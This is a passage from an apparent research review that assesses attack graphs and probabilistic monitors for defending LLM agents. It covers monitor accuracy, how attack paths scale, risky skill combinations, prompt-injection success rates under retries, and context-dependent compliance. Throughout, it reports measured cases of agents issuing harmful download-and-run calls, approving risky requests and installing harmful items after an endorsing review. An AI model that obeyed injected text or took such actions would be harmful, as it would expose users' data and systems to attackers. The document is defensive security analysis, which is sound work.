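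The worst-case risk also becomes less informative as a task gets longer. Suppose an agent combines fifty files, each with a 2% chance of being sensitive. The worst-case risk is 50 × 0.02 = 1, so the monitor would block the result under any limit below 1. If the chances were independent, the risk would be about 0.64. Solko-Breslin and colleagues acknowledge that this problem affects any method that makes no assumptions about correlations.

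Someone also has to describe what each tool does to sensitive data. This is easy for a command that copies a file, but some of the benchmark's commands needed hand-written models. Agents often write and run their own scripts, which nobody can describe in advance.

### Learning the probabilities from agents' behaviour

Another option is to record an agent's runs and count what it does. *ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025; an earlier version was called Pro2Guard) describes a monitor that learns a Markov chain from recorded runs. A Markov chain is a set of states with a probability for each move between them, and it assumes the next state depends only on the current one.

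*ProbGuard* reduces each situation to a few yes-or-no facts, such as whether the stove is on and whether a household robot is in the kitchen. It estimates the probability of moving from one situation to another from how often that move occurred, with a small correction for moves that are possible but rare. While the agent runs, *ProbGuard* calculates the probability that the agent will stay safe and intervenes if it falls below a threshold.

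The team tested this on simulated household tasks with an agent that used GPT-4o-mini. Without the monitor, the agent behaved unsafely in 40.6% of runs and completed 59.4% of tasks. A strict version of the monitor that stopped the agent reduced unsafe behaviour to 2.6% but also cut task completion to 10.4%. Adding a warning to the agent's prompt gave a better balance, with 14.1% unsafe behaviour and 47.7% completion.

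The probabilities are rough because the researchers used 30 runs per task. They calculated that it would take between 530 and about 100,000 runs to formally guarantee that the household estimates were within 0.1 of the truth.

*SafetyDrift* (Dhodapkar and Pishori, 2026) studies tasks closer to those in this field, such as answering clients and exporting databases. Each state records the most sensitive data the agent has seen, the most powerful type of tool it has used, and whether its actions can be undone. The first two can never decrease, which resembles the monotonicity assumption in attack graphs. Twelve rules assign each state one of five risk levels, from "safe" to "violated".

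Repeated runs of 40 tasks with Claude Sonnet produced 357 traces. An agent at the "mild" level had a 13% chance of moving to "violated" in the next step. If **P** is the matrix of these one-step probabilities, **P**⁵ gives the probabilities over five steps, and the risk from "mild" is 46%. That risk was 85% in research and communication tasks but below 5% in system administration and debugging.

Dhodapkar and Pishori also report that every agent will eventually violate safety if it runs forever. This follows from their model's design, in which an agent always has some chance of reaching the "violated" level and can't leave it, so it isn't evidence that real agents inevitably do harm.

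The monitor caught 94.7% of violations in the test traces and raised false alarms on 11.8% of the safe ones. A language model that judged each step separately caught 52.6%, with false alarms on 38.2%. The type of task explains most of the monitor's performance. All 100 communication traces ended in a violation, as did 80 of 100 data-handling traces, compared with six of the other 157. A rule that flagged every communication and data-handling task, without looking at the agent's actions, would have caught 96.8% of violations in the full set with 11.7% false alarms. The Markov chain may therefore add very little.

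The violations also result partly from how the steps were labelled. The software that labelled most steps looked at which tool the agent used, and couldn't check whether an email contained confidential data.

A statistical test rejected the assumption that the next state depends only on the present one. Using the two previous states as well as the present one raised the accuracy of next-step predictions from 75.3% to 83.6%. However, a monitor that also used one previous state caught no more violations than the original monitor, so the assumption's failure may matter little for detecting violations.

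Neither team describes injecting instructions into its agents' tasks, so the learned probabilities reflect how agents go wrong during ordinary work. An attacker who can influence what an agent reads could change those probabilities.

### Has anyone fitted a Bayesian attack graph to agents?

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a Bayesian attack graph fitted to language-model agents. The survey *LLM agents security duality* (2026) discusses ATAG and two other systems in its passage on modelling attack paths, but none of them is Bayesian. The Markov models use real agent behaviour but contain no attacker steps. Solko-Breslin and colleagues use probabilities and logical rules but analyse one run at a time.

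*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) uses Bayesian networks to estimate the harm from people who use AI to carry out cyberattacks, so it treats the AI as the attacker's tool rather than the target.

*MATRA* (2026) comes somewhat closer. It builds attack trees for the OpenClaw agent and assesses them for particular attackers, such as a malicious customer with little technical skill. It also gives a reason not to rely too much on the probability of an injection. Current defences can make a successful injection less likely but can't rule it out, so the damage depends mainly on what the agent can do. *MATRA* therefore recommends limiting the agent's network access, tools and permissions before relying on filters. A defender who can't remove every dangerous permission would still benefit from knowing which paths attackers are most likely to complete, but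 nobody has yet published a tested model that provides those probabilities.

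## Can all the paths be computed and listed?

Even with good probabilities, a defender can rank only the paths that an analysis finds. How hard they are to find depends on whether a program must produce a yes-or-no answer on whether an attacker can reach a goal, a graph of how the steps combine, or a list of every path in that graph. Programs can do the first two for very large systems, but listing every path can be impossible even for a graph that fits on one page.

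### Forty-two nodes and a million paths

Spera gives a fast procedure for deciding whether a goal is reachable. It counts how many of each rule's conditions the attacker still lacks. The procedure goes through the attacker's starting capabilities one at a time and lowers the count for each rule that needs that capability. When a rule's count reaches zero, its conclusion becomes a new capability to process in the same way. The procedure ends when no capabilities are left to process. With *n* capabilities and *m* rules of at most *k* conditions each, this takes on the order of *n* + *mk* steps. A system with 1,000 capabilities and 10,000 three-condition rules would need about 31,000 steps, which a laptop can easily handle.

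Building the graph takes little extra computation. In MulVAL, Ou and colleagues record each rule application, which adds only a fixed amount of work each time.

Listing the paths is much harder. Suppose an attack has ten stages and the attacker can choose between two methods at each stage. Give each method a node, and draw edges from it to both methods of the next stage. With an entry point and a goal, the graph has 22 nodes and 40 edges. But a path makes ten separate choices between two methods, so there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 paths. Each further stage adds two nodes and four edges, and doubles the number of paths:

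| Stages | Nodes | Edges | Paths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 22 | 40 | 1,024 |
| 20 | 42 | 80 | 1,048,576 |
| 30 | 62 | 120 | 1,073,741,824 |

The list of paths is too long to read, so a better algorithm for producing it wouldn't help, but a defender may not need the list. In a graph like this, a program can count the paths by adding up, at each node, the counts of the nodes that lead into it. It can also find the most likely path directly with a shortest-path algorithm, as Phillips and Swiler proposed. The defender can stop every path by blocking both methods at any one stage.

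### From five machines to fifty thousand

The earliest tools could take hours just to build the graph. In the 2002 paper that Longstaff and Wing reprinted, Sheyner and colleagues' tool took about five seconds on a small example, which had 2⁹¹ conceivable states but few reachable ones. An enlarged version of the example had five machines, including the attacker's, and 2²²⁹ conceivable states. Its graph took two hours to build and had 5,948 nodes and 68,364 edges.

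The model checking took only five minutes of those two hours. Sheyner and colleagues blamed the delay on their graph-generation code, which was slow partly because it was unfinished.

A deeper problem is that the graph can become very large even for a small network. When Ou and colleagues ran Sheyner's tool on ten machines with five vulnerabilities each, it took about 15 minutes and produced a graph with 10 million edges. The times aren't directly comparable, because the two models included different things. One cause of this size is that a state graph keeps every order in which an attacker could take unrelated steps. Ten break-ins that don't depend on one another can happen in 3,628,800 orders and pass through 1,024 states, though the order makes no difference to the defender.

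In 2005, Lippmann and Ingols found that no published system had analysed a network of more than 20 machines. They thought large organisations needed graphs for 10,000 to 100,000 machines.

If we assume monotonicity, meaning that an attacker never loses a capability, the order in which the attacker gains capabilities doesn't matter. The program can add each one once and never has to consider removing it. The number of capabilities grows polynomially with the size of the network, so the analysis finishes in polynomial time.

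The algorithm that Ammann, Wijesekera and Kaushik published in 2002 takes at most |*A*|² × |*E*| steps, where *A* is the set of conditions and *E* is the set of exploits. Ou and colleagues estimate that both sets grow with the square of the number of machines, *N*, because connections and exploits usually involve two machines. The bound therefore grows as (*N*²)² × *N*² = *N*⁶, so doubling the network could multiply the work by 64. Ou and colleagues call this estimate very conservative, but Ammann's team expected to handle only "tens or hundreds of hosts".

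MulVAL scales better. Its running time depends mainly on the rule that lets an attacker on one machine reach another, because that rule can apply in the most ways. The rule involves two machines, so *N* machines give at most *N*² combinations, or a million for 1,000 machines. The finished graph also grows no faster than *N*².

In 2006, Ou and colleagues built attack graphs for simulated networks of up to 1,000 machines, all connected to one another, on a Pentium 4 computer with 1 GB of memory. The largest graph nearly filled the memory. Running time grew faster than *N*² but slower than *N*³, where *N* is the number of machines. They attributed this growth to slow table look-ups.

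Lippmann and Ingols had suggested two more ways to reduce the computation. A program could group similar machines, such as those on a local network with the same vulnerabilities and connections, and treat each group as one machine. It could also build a smaller graph with only the information needed to answer the defender's main questions, such as which machines an attacker can reach from a given starting point.

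A year later, Ingols, Lippmann and Piwowarski (2006) presented the multiple-prerequisite graph, which grows almost in proportion to the size of a typical network. Their program processed simulated networks of over 50,000 machines in under four minutes. On a real network of over 250 machines, it helped find a previously unknown configuration error. *Modeling Modern Network Attacks and Countermeasures Using Attack Graphs*, a later paper on the NetSPA attack graph system, reports a time of under two minutes for more than 40,000 simulated machines with personal firewalls.

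These results are strong evidence that building attack graphs of networks can scale, but they don't show that the paths can be listed. MulVAL's original path generator had an exponential blow-up on a real network of only 20 machines, while the version that builds a graph without listing the paths handled 1,000.

Loops also complicate listing. For example, an attacker with full control of a machine can change its files, and changing those files may give the attacker full control. An edge that only leads back to an earlier step adds no new attack path. But a program can't delete every edge that points backward, because some may belong to valid paths that arrive from elsewhere. Ou and colleagues describe a test for useless edges that takes at most quadratic time in the size of the graph, but they left implementing it for future work.

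### Counting combinations of tools

An agent with *n* tools has 2ⁿ possible sets of tools. Thirty tools give more than a billion sets, and for the 12,230 tools that Zhao and colleagues collected, the number of sets has 3,682 digits.

In Spera's model, adding a capability never removes a danger. A program can therefore test all the tools together instead of examining the sets one by one. If the full set is safe, so is every smaller set. If it isn't, a dangerous combination exists, and the number of sets becomes a problem only if the defender wants a list of all the dangerous ones.

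A list of every path could be very long. Among the tools Zhao and colleagues confirmed, 487 fetch outside text, 406 read private data and 190 send data out, so there are about 37.6 million ways to choose one of each. Three short lists, one for each kind of tool, contain the same information.

How the rules are written matters for the same reason. A Datalog rule that names three separate tools could apply 37.6 million times to this collection. If one set of rules instead derives what each tool lets the agent do, and a final rule combines the three abilities, the engine needs only 1,083 applications to derive the abilities and one more to derive the data leak. Both versions derive the same leak, but only the first records every combination of tools separately.

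### Pairs and triples of skills

Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *When Safe Skills Collide*, examined combinations of skills, which are installable packages of instructions and code that add to an agent's abilities. They downloaded 1,520 skills from ClawHub, a public registry, and labelled each with whichever of eight capabilities it had, such as reading files or sending data over a network. They also defined ten forbidden patterns of two or three capabilities each. They called the 651 skills that matched no pattern on their own "individually safe".

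The number of combinations grows quickly with their size:

| Skills per combination | Combinations of the 651 skills | Checked? |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 211,575 | Yes |
| 3 | 45,770,725 | No |
| 4 | 7,414,857,450 | No |

The team checked every pair of skills and flagged 47,075 pairs as structural candidates. They left larger sets to future work, noting that a third skill could supply a capability that a pair lacks.

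That gap matters less than it appears to from the table, because each three-capability pattern contains one of the two-capability patterns. For example, the pattern for downloading and running a program combines network access, writing files and starting programs, and the last two are already a forbidden pair. So any larger set of individually safe skills that matches a pattern must include a flagged pair.

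Checking triples would still reveal some problems more serious than those found by checking pairs. For example, one skill might write files, another start programs and a third provide network access. The first two match a pattern that the team rates as high severity, and all three match one it rates as critical.

A different policy could require checking triples of skills. Exposure to untrusted content is one of the three ingredients in Willison's lethal trifecta, but Wang and colleagues leave it out of their static patterns. If a policy forbade only the full trifecta, three skills could violate it together even though every pair among them passed.

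Checking one skill as a user installs it is much easier than surveying every possible set of skills in a registry. Wang and colleagues propose a check that combines the capabilities of all installed skills, adds those of the new one, and looks for forbidden patterns that weren't there before. With ten patterns and eight capabilities, this takes at most a few dozen comparisons, however many skills the user has. A second mode compares the new skill with each installed one to show which pairs are responsible, so its work grows in proportion to the number installed. Both modes took under a millisecond per installation on the full collection of 1,520 skills.

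The check is fast partly because it only tests which capabilities are present. It doesn't determine whether data can pass from one skill to another or in what order an attack would happen. It also depends on the capability labels being correct.

### Running times for agents

No one has yet published running times for agents on the scale of the network tests with thousands of machines. Wang and colleagues report times for their install check, and Solko-Breslin and colleagues for their probability bounds. The bounds took a fraction of a second on average to calculate on the agent benchmarks, but each calculation covers a single run. Neither result shows how long it would take to build an attack graph for a company with hundreds of agents.

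*ATAG* reports no running times. MulVAL's engine may well be able to build larger graphs for it, but *ATAG* also lists every path, copying a path wherever it branches. It would end up with more than a million copies on the layered graph with 42 nodes.

The printed procedure also doesn't check whether a path has returned to an earlier step, so it would keep extending a path around a loop forever. Neither of *ATAG*'s two graphs contains a loop, but one could easily arise in an application where agents pass work back and forth, if the rules allowed each agent to compromise the other.

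### Does an agent ever lose a capability?

The fast methods for building attack graphs rely on monotonicity, which was controversial even for networks. *Rule-Based Topological Vulnerability Analysis* (2005) argues that monotonic methods can't represent real-world situations, and offers a more expressive technique that still scales better than model checking. Ou and colleagues, by contrast, argue that nearly all attacks have root causes in how a system is configured, and that an analyst can usually treat an attack as monotonic by ignoring its low-level details.

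Spera makes the same assumption about agents by treating a capability as always available once the system has derived it. None of the agent papers cited in this section reports testing this assumption on running agents. There are good reasons to doubt it, though the consequences depend on what the agent loses.

An agent's context has a limited length, so the software around the model may drop or summarise older text during a long task. An injected instruction could disappear before the agent reaches the tool that the attacker needs. A monotonic graph would still show the path, a false alarm that errs on the side of caution.

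The instruction might also persist in a file or in the agent's long-term memory. *ATAG*'s facts can record whether agents communicate through short-term memory, through long-term memory or by passing output directly, but its published rules treat all three the same way, so the graph is the same whether the instruction lasts for one session or for months.

Truncation is more dangerous when it removes a protection. Suppose a user tells an agent at the start of a task not to email anyone outside the company, and that message later drops out of the context. An attacker may then have an easier route. A monotonic analysis can represent this if it has a rule for removing a protection. *ATAG* treats missing guardrails as fixed inputs and has no such rule, so its graph could miss a real path.

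Revoking a permission usually has a more predictable effect. If an administrator cancels an agent's access to a database, some paths in the old graph stop working, and the defender can rebuild the graph without that permission. But revocation can't take back leaked data, so it's sensible to assume that an attacker's knowledge only grows, even when this assumption, called monotonicity, is a poor one for what an agent can do.

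Some defences work by taking access away. Under Invariant's one-repository rule for GitHub, an agent that reads a public issue loses access to private repositories for the rest of that session. A graph that treats access to both as permanent would still show the leak that the rule prevents. Representing the rule properly requires some information about the order of actions, which monotonic methods leave out to save time.

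Tools can also change after installation, for instance when an MCP server adds a tool or an update gives a skill a new capability. These changes can create paths that the old graph doesn't contain. This doesn't contradict monotonicity, because the analysis was correct for the tools it covered. Wang and colleagues' check runs when a user installs a skill, so it would have to run again after each update.

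In the Datalog paper, Spera applies an established method for updating a result when facts or rules change, without repeating the whole analysis. After a deletion, the program removes the conclusions that depended on the deleted item, then restores any that it can still derive another way. Spera's bound for updating a map of an agent's safe capabilities is |Δ| × (*n* + *mk*) steps, where |Δ| measures how much a change affects. Recomputing the map has a bound of |*V*| × (*n* + *mk*), where |*V*| is the total number of capabilities. For a change that affects five of 1,000 capabilities, the update's bound is 200 times smaller. This makes frequent updates plausible, provided that the program receives notice when a tool changes.

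## Does a path in the graph become an action by the model?

An attack graph can list every path correctly and still include many that no agent ever takes. In an injection-to-action chain, the uncertain edge is the one from the planted text to the model's tool call. The injection may work once in fifty attempts, only during certain tasks, or only until the operator switches models.

### The same text, run again

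The software that runs a language model usually picks each piece of text partly at random, using probabilities the model calculates, so the same email can have different results. Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026) therefore tested each injected text six times in *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*. They used AgentDojo, a benchmark that simulates office work, banking, travel booking and team chat. An attack succeeds in AgentDojo only if the simulated environment ends up as the attacker wanted, so it doesn't count if the model only says it will obey.

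On Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, a bare instruction worked about 25% of the time in the team-chat tasks and about 20% in banking, but almost never in office work or travel booking.

The choice of model mattered even more. The best automated attack succeeded 45.2% of the time against Qwen3-4B and 4.7% of the time against GPT-5. In a separate test, injected texts that had worked on Qwen3-4B succeeded 22% to 36% of the time on larger Qwen models, but less than 2% of the time on GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

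An attack success rate therefore describes a combination of model, task and attack, while ATAG's facts record only the model and the attack.

Attacks can also have a low success rate because the model is too weak to carry them out. Gemma3-4B resisted the attacks better than Qwen3-4B but was worse at the ordinary tasks, and Hofer and colleagues suspect that it sometimes wasn't capable enough to do what the attacker asked. Replacing such a model with a more capable one could open a path that had seemed closed.

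### What retries do to a small probability

An attacker who fails can usually try again, since another email or another issue on a public repository costs almost nothing. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p* and the attempts are independent, all *k* of them fail with probability (1 − *p*)ᵏ. The probability that at least one succeeds is therefore

1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ.

With *p* at 1%, the formula gives 9.6% after ten attempts, 63.4% after 100 and 99.3% after 500. For any *p* above zero, the result approaches 100% as the number of attempts grows. If the formula were right, a patient attacker would eventually complete almost every path in the graph, and the deterministic assumption would be a good approximation.

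But the attempts aren't independent. They all target the same model, which usually has the same tools and system prompt, so whatever made the model ignore the first text may make it ignore the next fifty.

Anthropic has published enough figures to show how much this matters. They come from system cards, the documents in which a developer reports its tests of a new model. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives results from a benchmark by Gray Swan, a security company, and VentureBeat gives results for Claude Opus 4.6 operating a graphical interface without additional safeguards. The last column applies the formula to the success rate for a single attempt:

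| Model | Attempts | One attempt, measured | All attempts, measured | All attempts, by formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 10 | 4.7% | 33.6% | 38.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 100 | 4.7% | 63% | 99.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 200 | 17.8% | 78.6% | over 99.9% |

The formula's predictions are fairly close for ten attempts and much too high for 100. For Opus 4.6, the predicted rate exceeds the measured 78.6% at the eighth attempt.

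This pattern makes sense if some test scenarios are much easier to attack than others. Suppose each attempt succeeds 7.46% of the time in 63% of the scenarios and never in the rest. The average success rate is then 4.7% after one attempt, as in the Opus 4.5 test, and 34.0% after ten. After 100 attempts it is 63.0%, because an attack has by then succeeded in almost every scenario where it can. I chose these numbers to fit the results, and many other mixtures would fit about as well. But any variation between scenarios makes the success rate after repeated attempts lower than the formula predicts.

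The formula implies that an attacker who keeps trying will eventually succeed on any path. But the measured results suggest that some paths could still fail after 100 or 200 attempts, and a defender can't identify those paths from an average success rate.

Hofer and colleagues found a clear example of this with GPT-5. Two kinds of automated attack had almost the same average success rate, 4.5% and 4.7%. But over four attempts, the first succeeded at least once on about 14% of the 80 combinations of user task and attacker goal, and the second on 30%. (The formula doesn't apply here with *k* = 4, because the team ran each attempt six times.) The first attack worked fairly reliably on a few combinations, while the second worked occasionally on many. A graph that stored only the average would score the two attacks almost the same.

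Independence can also fail in the attacker's favour if the attacker learns from each failure or gets better tools. When GPT-5 wrote the injected texts instead of the weaker GPT-5-mini, the second attack's average success rate against the same target model, GPT-5, rose from 0.4% to 4.7%.

### The newer system cards

Attack success rates have fallen a lot since Opus 4.5. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that attackers succeeded in none of 129 browser scenarios against Claude Opus 5. On a general test by Gray Swan, their success rate after 15 attempts was 2.0%, compared with 5.5% for the earlier Opus 4.8.

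These results are impressive, but they don't justify deleting the edge from the graph. If the 129 scenarios were independent tests, the Clopper–Pearson upper bound on the true success rate would still be about 2.3%. On the Gray Swan test, extrapolating from 2.0% after 15 attempts with the independence formula gives about 13% after 100. The formula overestimated the rate for the earlier models and may well do so here, but the figure after 15 attempts isn't enough to tell.

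A single model's vulnerability also depends on the setting. According to VentureBeat, 200 attack attempts on Opus 4.6 in a constrained coding environment all failed. In the graphical interface, the attack success rate reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt without safeguards and 57.1% with them. So a coding agent and an agent that clicks through websites may need very different success probabilities on the same edge, even if both run on Opus 4.6.

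New releases also don't improve on every test. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5 had the best result then recorded on Gray Swan's benchmark, but scored between two older models on safety tests for coding and computer use. In September 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 called Mythos 5.1 the company's most robust model so far on the external benchmark. The Opus 5 figures are already a few months out of date, because Anthropic released another generation in November. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reviews that generation's system card.

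### SkillReact: how many flagged pairs are real?

All of these tests start with an attack and measure how often it works. With their SkillReact framework, Wang and colleagues instead started with pairs of skills that a static analysis had flagged, then checked how many were correctly flagged and whether a model would act on them.

The software flagged 22.25% of the pairs of individually safe skills on ClawHub. The team treats this as an upper limit, because the software identifies capabilities by matching patterns in each skill's code and description. For example, it might label a skill as handling credentials when the description says that the skill needs no API keys. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 relabelled 50 of the skills, its labels matched the software's only slightly more often than they would have by chance.

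To estimate how many flags were real, the team drew 200 cases, 20 for each of the ten forbidden patterns. Each case consisted of a pair of skills and one pattern the pair matched. Two language models from different companies judged every case, and then a person reviewed it. A case counted as valid if both capabilities existed and the harm was plausible.

The reviewer accepted 39 of the 200. The share varied a lot by pattern:

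| Pattern | Valid cases | Share of all flags |
|---|---|---|
| Reading files and sending data out | 2 of 20 | 42.7% |
| Reading environment settings and sending data out | 5 of 20 | 22.6% |
| Using credentials and sending data out | 5 of 20 | 17.2% |
| Reading environment settings and starting programs | 9 of 20 | 1.5% |
| Downloading, saving and running a program | 2 of 20 | 1.0% |

Weighting all ten patterns by how often they occur gives a valid share of 18.2%, with a 95% confidence interval from 11.3% to 27.4%.

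The 18.2% is a share of flags, and a pair can have several flags because it can match several patterns. The 47,075 flagged pairs had 78,878 flags in total, of which about 14,400 would be valid at that rate. Each risky pair has at least one valid flag, so this estimate implies that at most 6.8% of all pairs are risky. If the flags on a pair tend to be right or wrong together, the figure is about 4%. Both figures are far below the 22.25% of pairs that were flagged.

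Wang and colleagues acknowledge as a weakness that the audit had only one reviewer, who could see both models' verdicts before deciding. The reviewer upheld the models' verdicts in all 159 cases where they agreed. Those verdicts may all have been correct, but a reviewer who hadn't seen them might have disagreed with some.

### Three Claude models and one request

Even a valid pair is only a candidate based on the graph's structure. To see whether models would act on one, the team ran models in Claude Code with a command shell, a file-reading tool and no confirmation prompts. They counted a trial only if the model issued a tool call towards the harmful goal. They recorded the commands but did not test whether any would have worked.

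The best-known result concerns the pattern of downloading and running a program. The researchers took 13 pairs of skills that all included the same popular Apple Notes skill, gave Claude Haiku 4.5 the text of both skills in a pair, and asked it directly to take the harmful action. The model issued a harmful call in all 39 trials. In 36 it tried to download and run the program, and in the other three it only tried to download it.

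The team then repeated the request on three of the pairs with cleaner settings, running nine trials per model. Haiku 4.5 tried to download and run the program every time. Opus 4.7 tried to download the program but not run it in eight trials, and refused in the other. Sonnet 4.6 refused all nine times. A deterministic graph would contain the same path for all three models, but it would correctly predict the full sequence only for Haiku.

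Sonnet 4.6 appeared to be the safest of the three models when the researchers supplied the text of real skills, but not when they described pairs of capabilities in the abstract. With real skill texts, it issued no harmful calls in 80 trials across several patterns and styles of request. In an earlier batch, which used abstract descriptions with three kinds of harm and three styles of request, Sonnet issued harmful calls in 10 of 27 trials, Haiku 4.5 in four and Opus 4 in three.

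Haiku's perfect record also didn't generalise to a simpler setup with other patterns and shorter skill texts, where neither Haiku nor Sonnet issued a harmful call in 24 trials each.

Most importantly for this topic, the harmful request in the 39 trials came straight from the user, not from an injection. When the researchers planted the request in other content, the models issued no harmful calls in 27 trials of the earlier batch, and none in 17 trials where a file carried the instruction. These results are encouraging, but zero in 27 is compatible with a true rate of about 10%, and the injections were simpler than the attacks that Hofer and colleagues tested.

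The direct-request results fit the identity graphs better, such as Shamir's example of the junior employee who only has to ask.

### Compliance was highest with no skills at all

Haiku's result could mean that the pair of skills led it into the harmful action, or that it would have obeyed the same request anyway. Wang and colleagues tried to separate these explanations by keeping the request the same and changing only the installed skills. They used six models from companies other than Anthropic and ran each one three times per condition:

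| Installed skills | Replies that complied |
|---|---|
| None | 17 of 18 |
| Only the shared skill | 12 of 18 |
| Only its partner | 11 of 18 |
| An unrelated pair | 12 of 18 |
| The flagged pair | 11 of 18 |

The models complied about as often with the flagged pair installed (the last row) as with an unrelated pair, and most often with no skills installed. If the flagged pair had caused the behaviour, compliance should have been highest in the last row. The team concludes that the request and the model's own disposition explain most of the behaviour, but doesn't explain why compliance was highest without skills. Perhaps the extra text made the request look out of place, but the experiment doesn't test that.

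This undermines the 39 out of 39 result as proof that flagged pairs are dangerous, but doesn't show that combinations are harmless. The six models only wrote replies and had no tools, so the control couldn't measure whether adding a second skill makes a new harmful action possible. The Claude trials couldn't measure that well either, because the agent already had a command shell, which can download and run a program without any skill. A better test would use an agent that lacks one of the capabilities until the second skill supplies it. The team also didn't repeat the control on Haiku, so the pair might still have had some effect there.

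### Edges that exist only in context

A model might refuse a harmful request from a stranger but carry out the same action when an earlier step makes it look normal. *Benign in Isolation, Harmful in Composition* (Xie, Du and colleagues, 2026) accounts for this by making the graph's edges depend on context. It defines the graph as *G*ₕ = (*V*, *E*ₕ), where *V* is the set of skills and *E*ₕ is the set of edges that exist under a context *h*, which includes the user's task, the agent's memory of the session and the outputs of earlier steps.

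An edge from one skill to another means that the first skill's output affects how the agent uses the second. That output might be the name of a file to act on, or a security report that makes a later installation look reasonable. Two skills can be connected during one task but not another, but the static analyses in earlier sections keep every edge that could exist in some context.

Each path *π* then has a risk

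*r*_π(*h*) = *a*_π(*h*) × *q*_π(*h*),

where *a* is the probability that the agent follows the path in that context, and *q* is the probability that following it ends in harm. Both can change with *h*. If an agent follows a path in 20% of runs and half of those end in harm, the risk is 10%.

To test the idea, Xie and colleagues built SCR-Bench, a set of simulated environments with three parts. As in AgentDojo, a trial succeeds only if it changes the environment. They normally ran each case five times.

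The first part has 150 cases, each with a skill that finds things and a skill that acts on them. For example, one might list devices and the other control them. A trial counts as harmful only if the second skill acts on the same target that the first one found. Across nine models, the average harmful rate was 0% with only the first skill and 1.4% with only the second. It rose to 33.6% with both installed and an ordinary request that didn't tell the model to combine them. Telling the model to use both raised the rate only to 35.9%, so most of the models that would combine the skills did so without being told.

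The near-zero success rates for single skills are less informative than they look, because a read-only skill can't change anything and so could never succeed under this definition. The differences between models are more useful, since every model had the same cases.

The second part tests whether a favourable review from another skill affects the model's later decision when it is asked to install something harmful. In 401 trials per model, the average installation rate was 1.1% without the review and 83.9% with it.

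The third part has 118 cases in which the model has to approve or reject a risky request, for example in finance, human resources or privacy. Ten models approved an average of 15.7% of the requests when the context contained unrelated text, 27.0% when it contained a related task description, and 34.0% when it contained strongly worded advice that did not authorise the request.

Individual models differed enormously, and a model that did well on one part could do badly on another:

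| Model | Harmful action with both skills | Harmful installation after endorsement | Risky approvals with strong advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.0% | 100.0% | 13.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.3% | 25.2% | 17.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 4.4% | 96.5% | 7.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 48.1% | Not reported | 17.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 30.0% | 97.8% | 35.0% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 75.5% | 100.0% | 47.3% |

Opus 4.5 never completed the first kind of path and always completed the second. Without the endorsement, it never installed the harmful item in 401 trials. A graph could not describe this behavior with one success rate per model or with a fixed rate on the installation edge, because that rate went from 0% to 100% when the context changed.

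Context dependence is a better argument against the deterministic assumption than the randomness of individual runs. A defender can measure randomness and average it out, but can't assign a number to a context-dependent edge without knowing what the earlier steps put in the context. An interaction rule could in principle include a favourable review among its conditions, but somebody would have to think of that condition first, and there is no obvious end to the list of things that might make an action look legitimate.

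The results come from simulated cases that the researchers designed, so they don't show how often such contexts occur in ordinary work. The trials also measure only the combined risk, *a* × *q*. A low score could mean that the model didn't start down the path or that it stopped before the harmful step, and a defender might respond differently to each.

Xie and colleagues also estimate the risk of a whole system, using a formula of the same form as the one for retries:

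*R* = 1 − (1 − *r̄*)ᴺ,

where *N* is the number of paths and *r̄* is their average risk. With a thousand paths that each have a risk of 0.1%, this gives 63%. The team describes it as an approximation and doesn't claim that real failures are independent. The caution is sensible, because the paths run on the same model and share many skills. The worst-case bound that Solko-Breslin and colleagues use avoids assuming independence, but here it would be 100%.

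### Longer chains can be more likely

In *CompoSkill*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found that with one model on one platform, the average success rate rose from 35.2% for two-skill chains to 55.4% for three, then fell to 21.8% for six. Independent steps with a fixed success rate below 100% would not produce that rise, because each added step would make a chain less likely to succeed.

Any ranking that multiplies fixed probabilities along a path handles this poorly. Phillips and Swiler's shortest-path method, for example, can never rank an extended path above the shorter path it extends. That is usually reasonable on a computer network, because an extra break-in is an extra chance to fail. With an agent, an extra step also changes the text the model reads before its next decision, and the endorsement results show how much this can matter.

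### The next model may follow the path

Defenders who use reachability graphs have good reason to keep a path on their list even if today's model refuses to follow it, because the path still exists and the operator may install a different model next month. In Xie and colleagues' first test, GPT-5.4 completed 4.4% of the harmful actions and GPT-5.5 completed 48.1%, with the same skills and cases. A defender who had removed a path because GPT-5.4 rarely followed it would have had to put it back after a routine upgrade.

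An upgrade can also make a model less likely to take a given step. Opus 4.5 installed the endorsed item in every trial, while Opus 4.6 did so in 25.2% of them. But Opus 4.6 approved slightly more of the risky requests. The newer system cards suggest that resistance to injections is improving overall, at least for Anthropic's models, so a defender could reasonably expect the next model to be more resistant on average. But an average improvement gives little assurance about any particular path. Some operators will also switch to a cheaper or less resistant model, so an agent won't necessarily use models in the order companies release them.

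Wang and colleagues similarly describe the installed skills as determining what the agent can reach, and the model as determining whether it goes there. They consider the finding about skills more durable, and recommend checking combinations of skills at installation and isolating capabilities from one another. Removing a permission closes the path for every model, while a refusal needs retesting whenever the model changes.

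I find this reply convincing for real paths that the current model refuses to follow, but their audit shows that many flagged paths don't exist. When software misreads a skill's description and wrongly labels the skill as able to send data, no future model will be able to send data with it, and keeping the path on the list only wastes the defender's time. A low attack success rate doesn't distinguish these false paths from real ones that the model refuses. Someone has to check whether the tools have the abilities listed in the graph, which doesn't require running the model.

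## Are ranked paths a better guide than blocking unsafe calls as they happen?

A defender who has removed the false paths from an attack graph still has to decide what to fix first. Ranking the remaining paths helps only if attackers tend to succeed on the ones near the top. The defender could instead put a reference monitor in front of the agent's tools to block unsafe calls, whichever path led to them.

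### Choosing what to fix

The simplest method is to sort the paths by score, as *ATAG* does. But a defender can't tell from a score which step of a path to remove, and cutting the top path may leave many others open. Phillips and Swiler's advice to look for edges that many good paths share is more useful. A defender can also ignore the scores and look for the smallest set of fixes that cuts every path.

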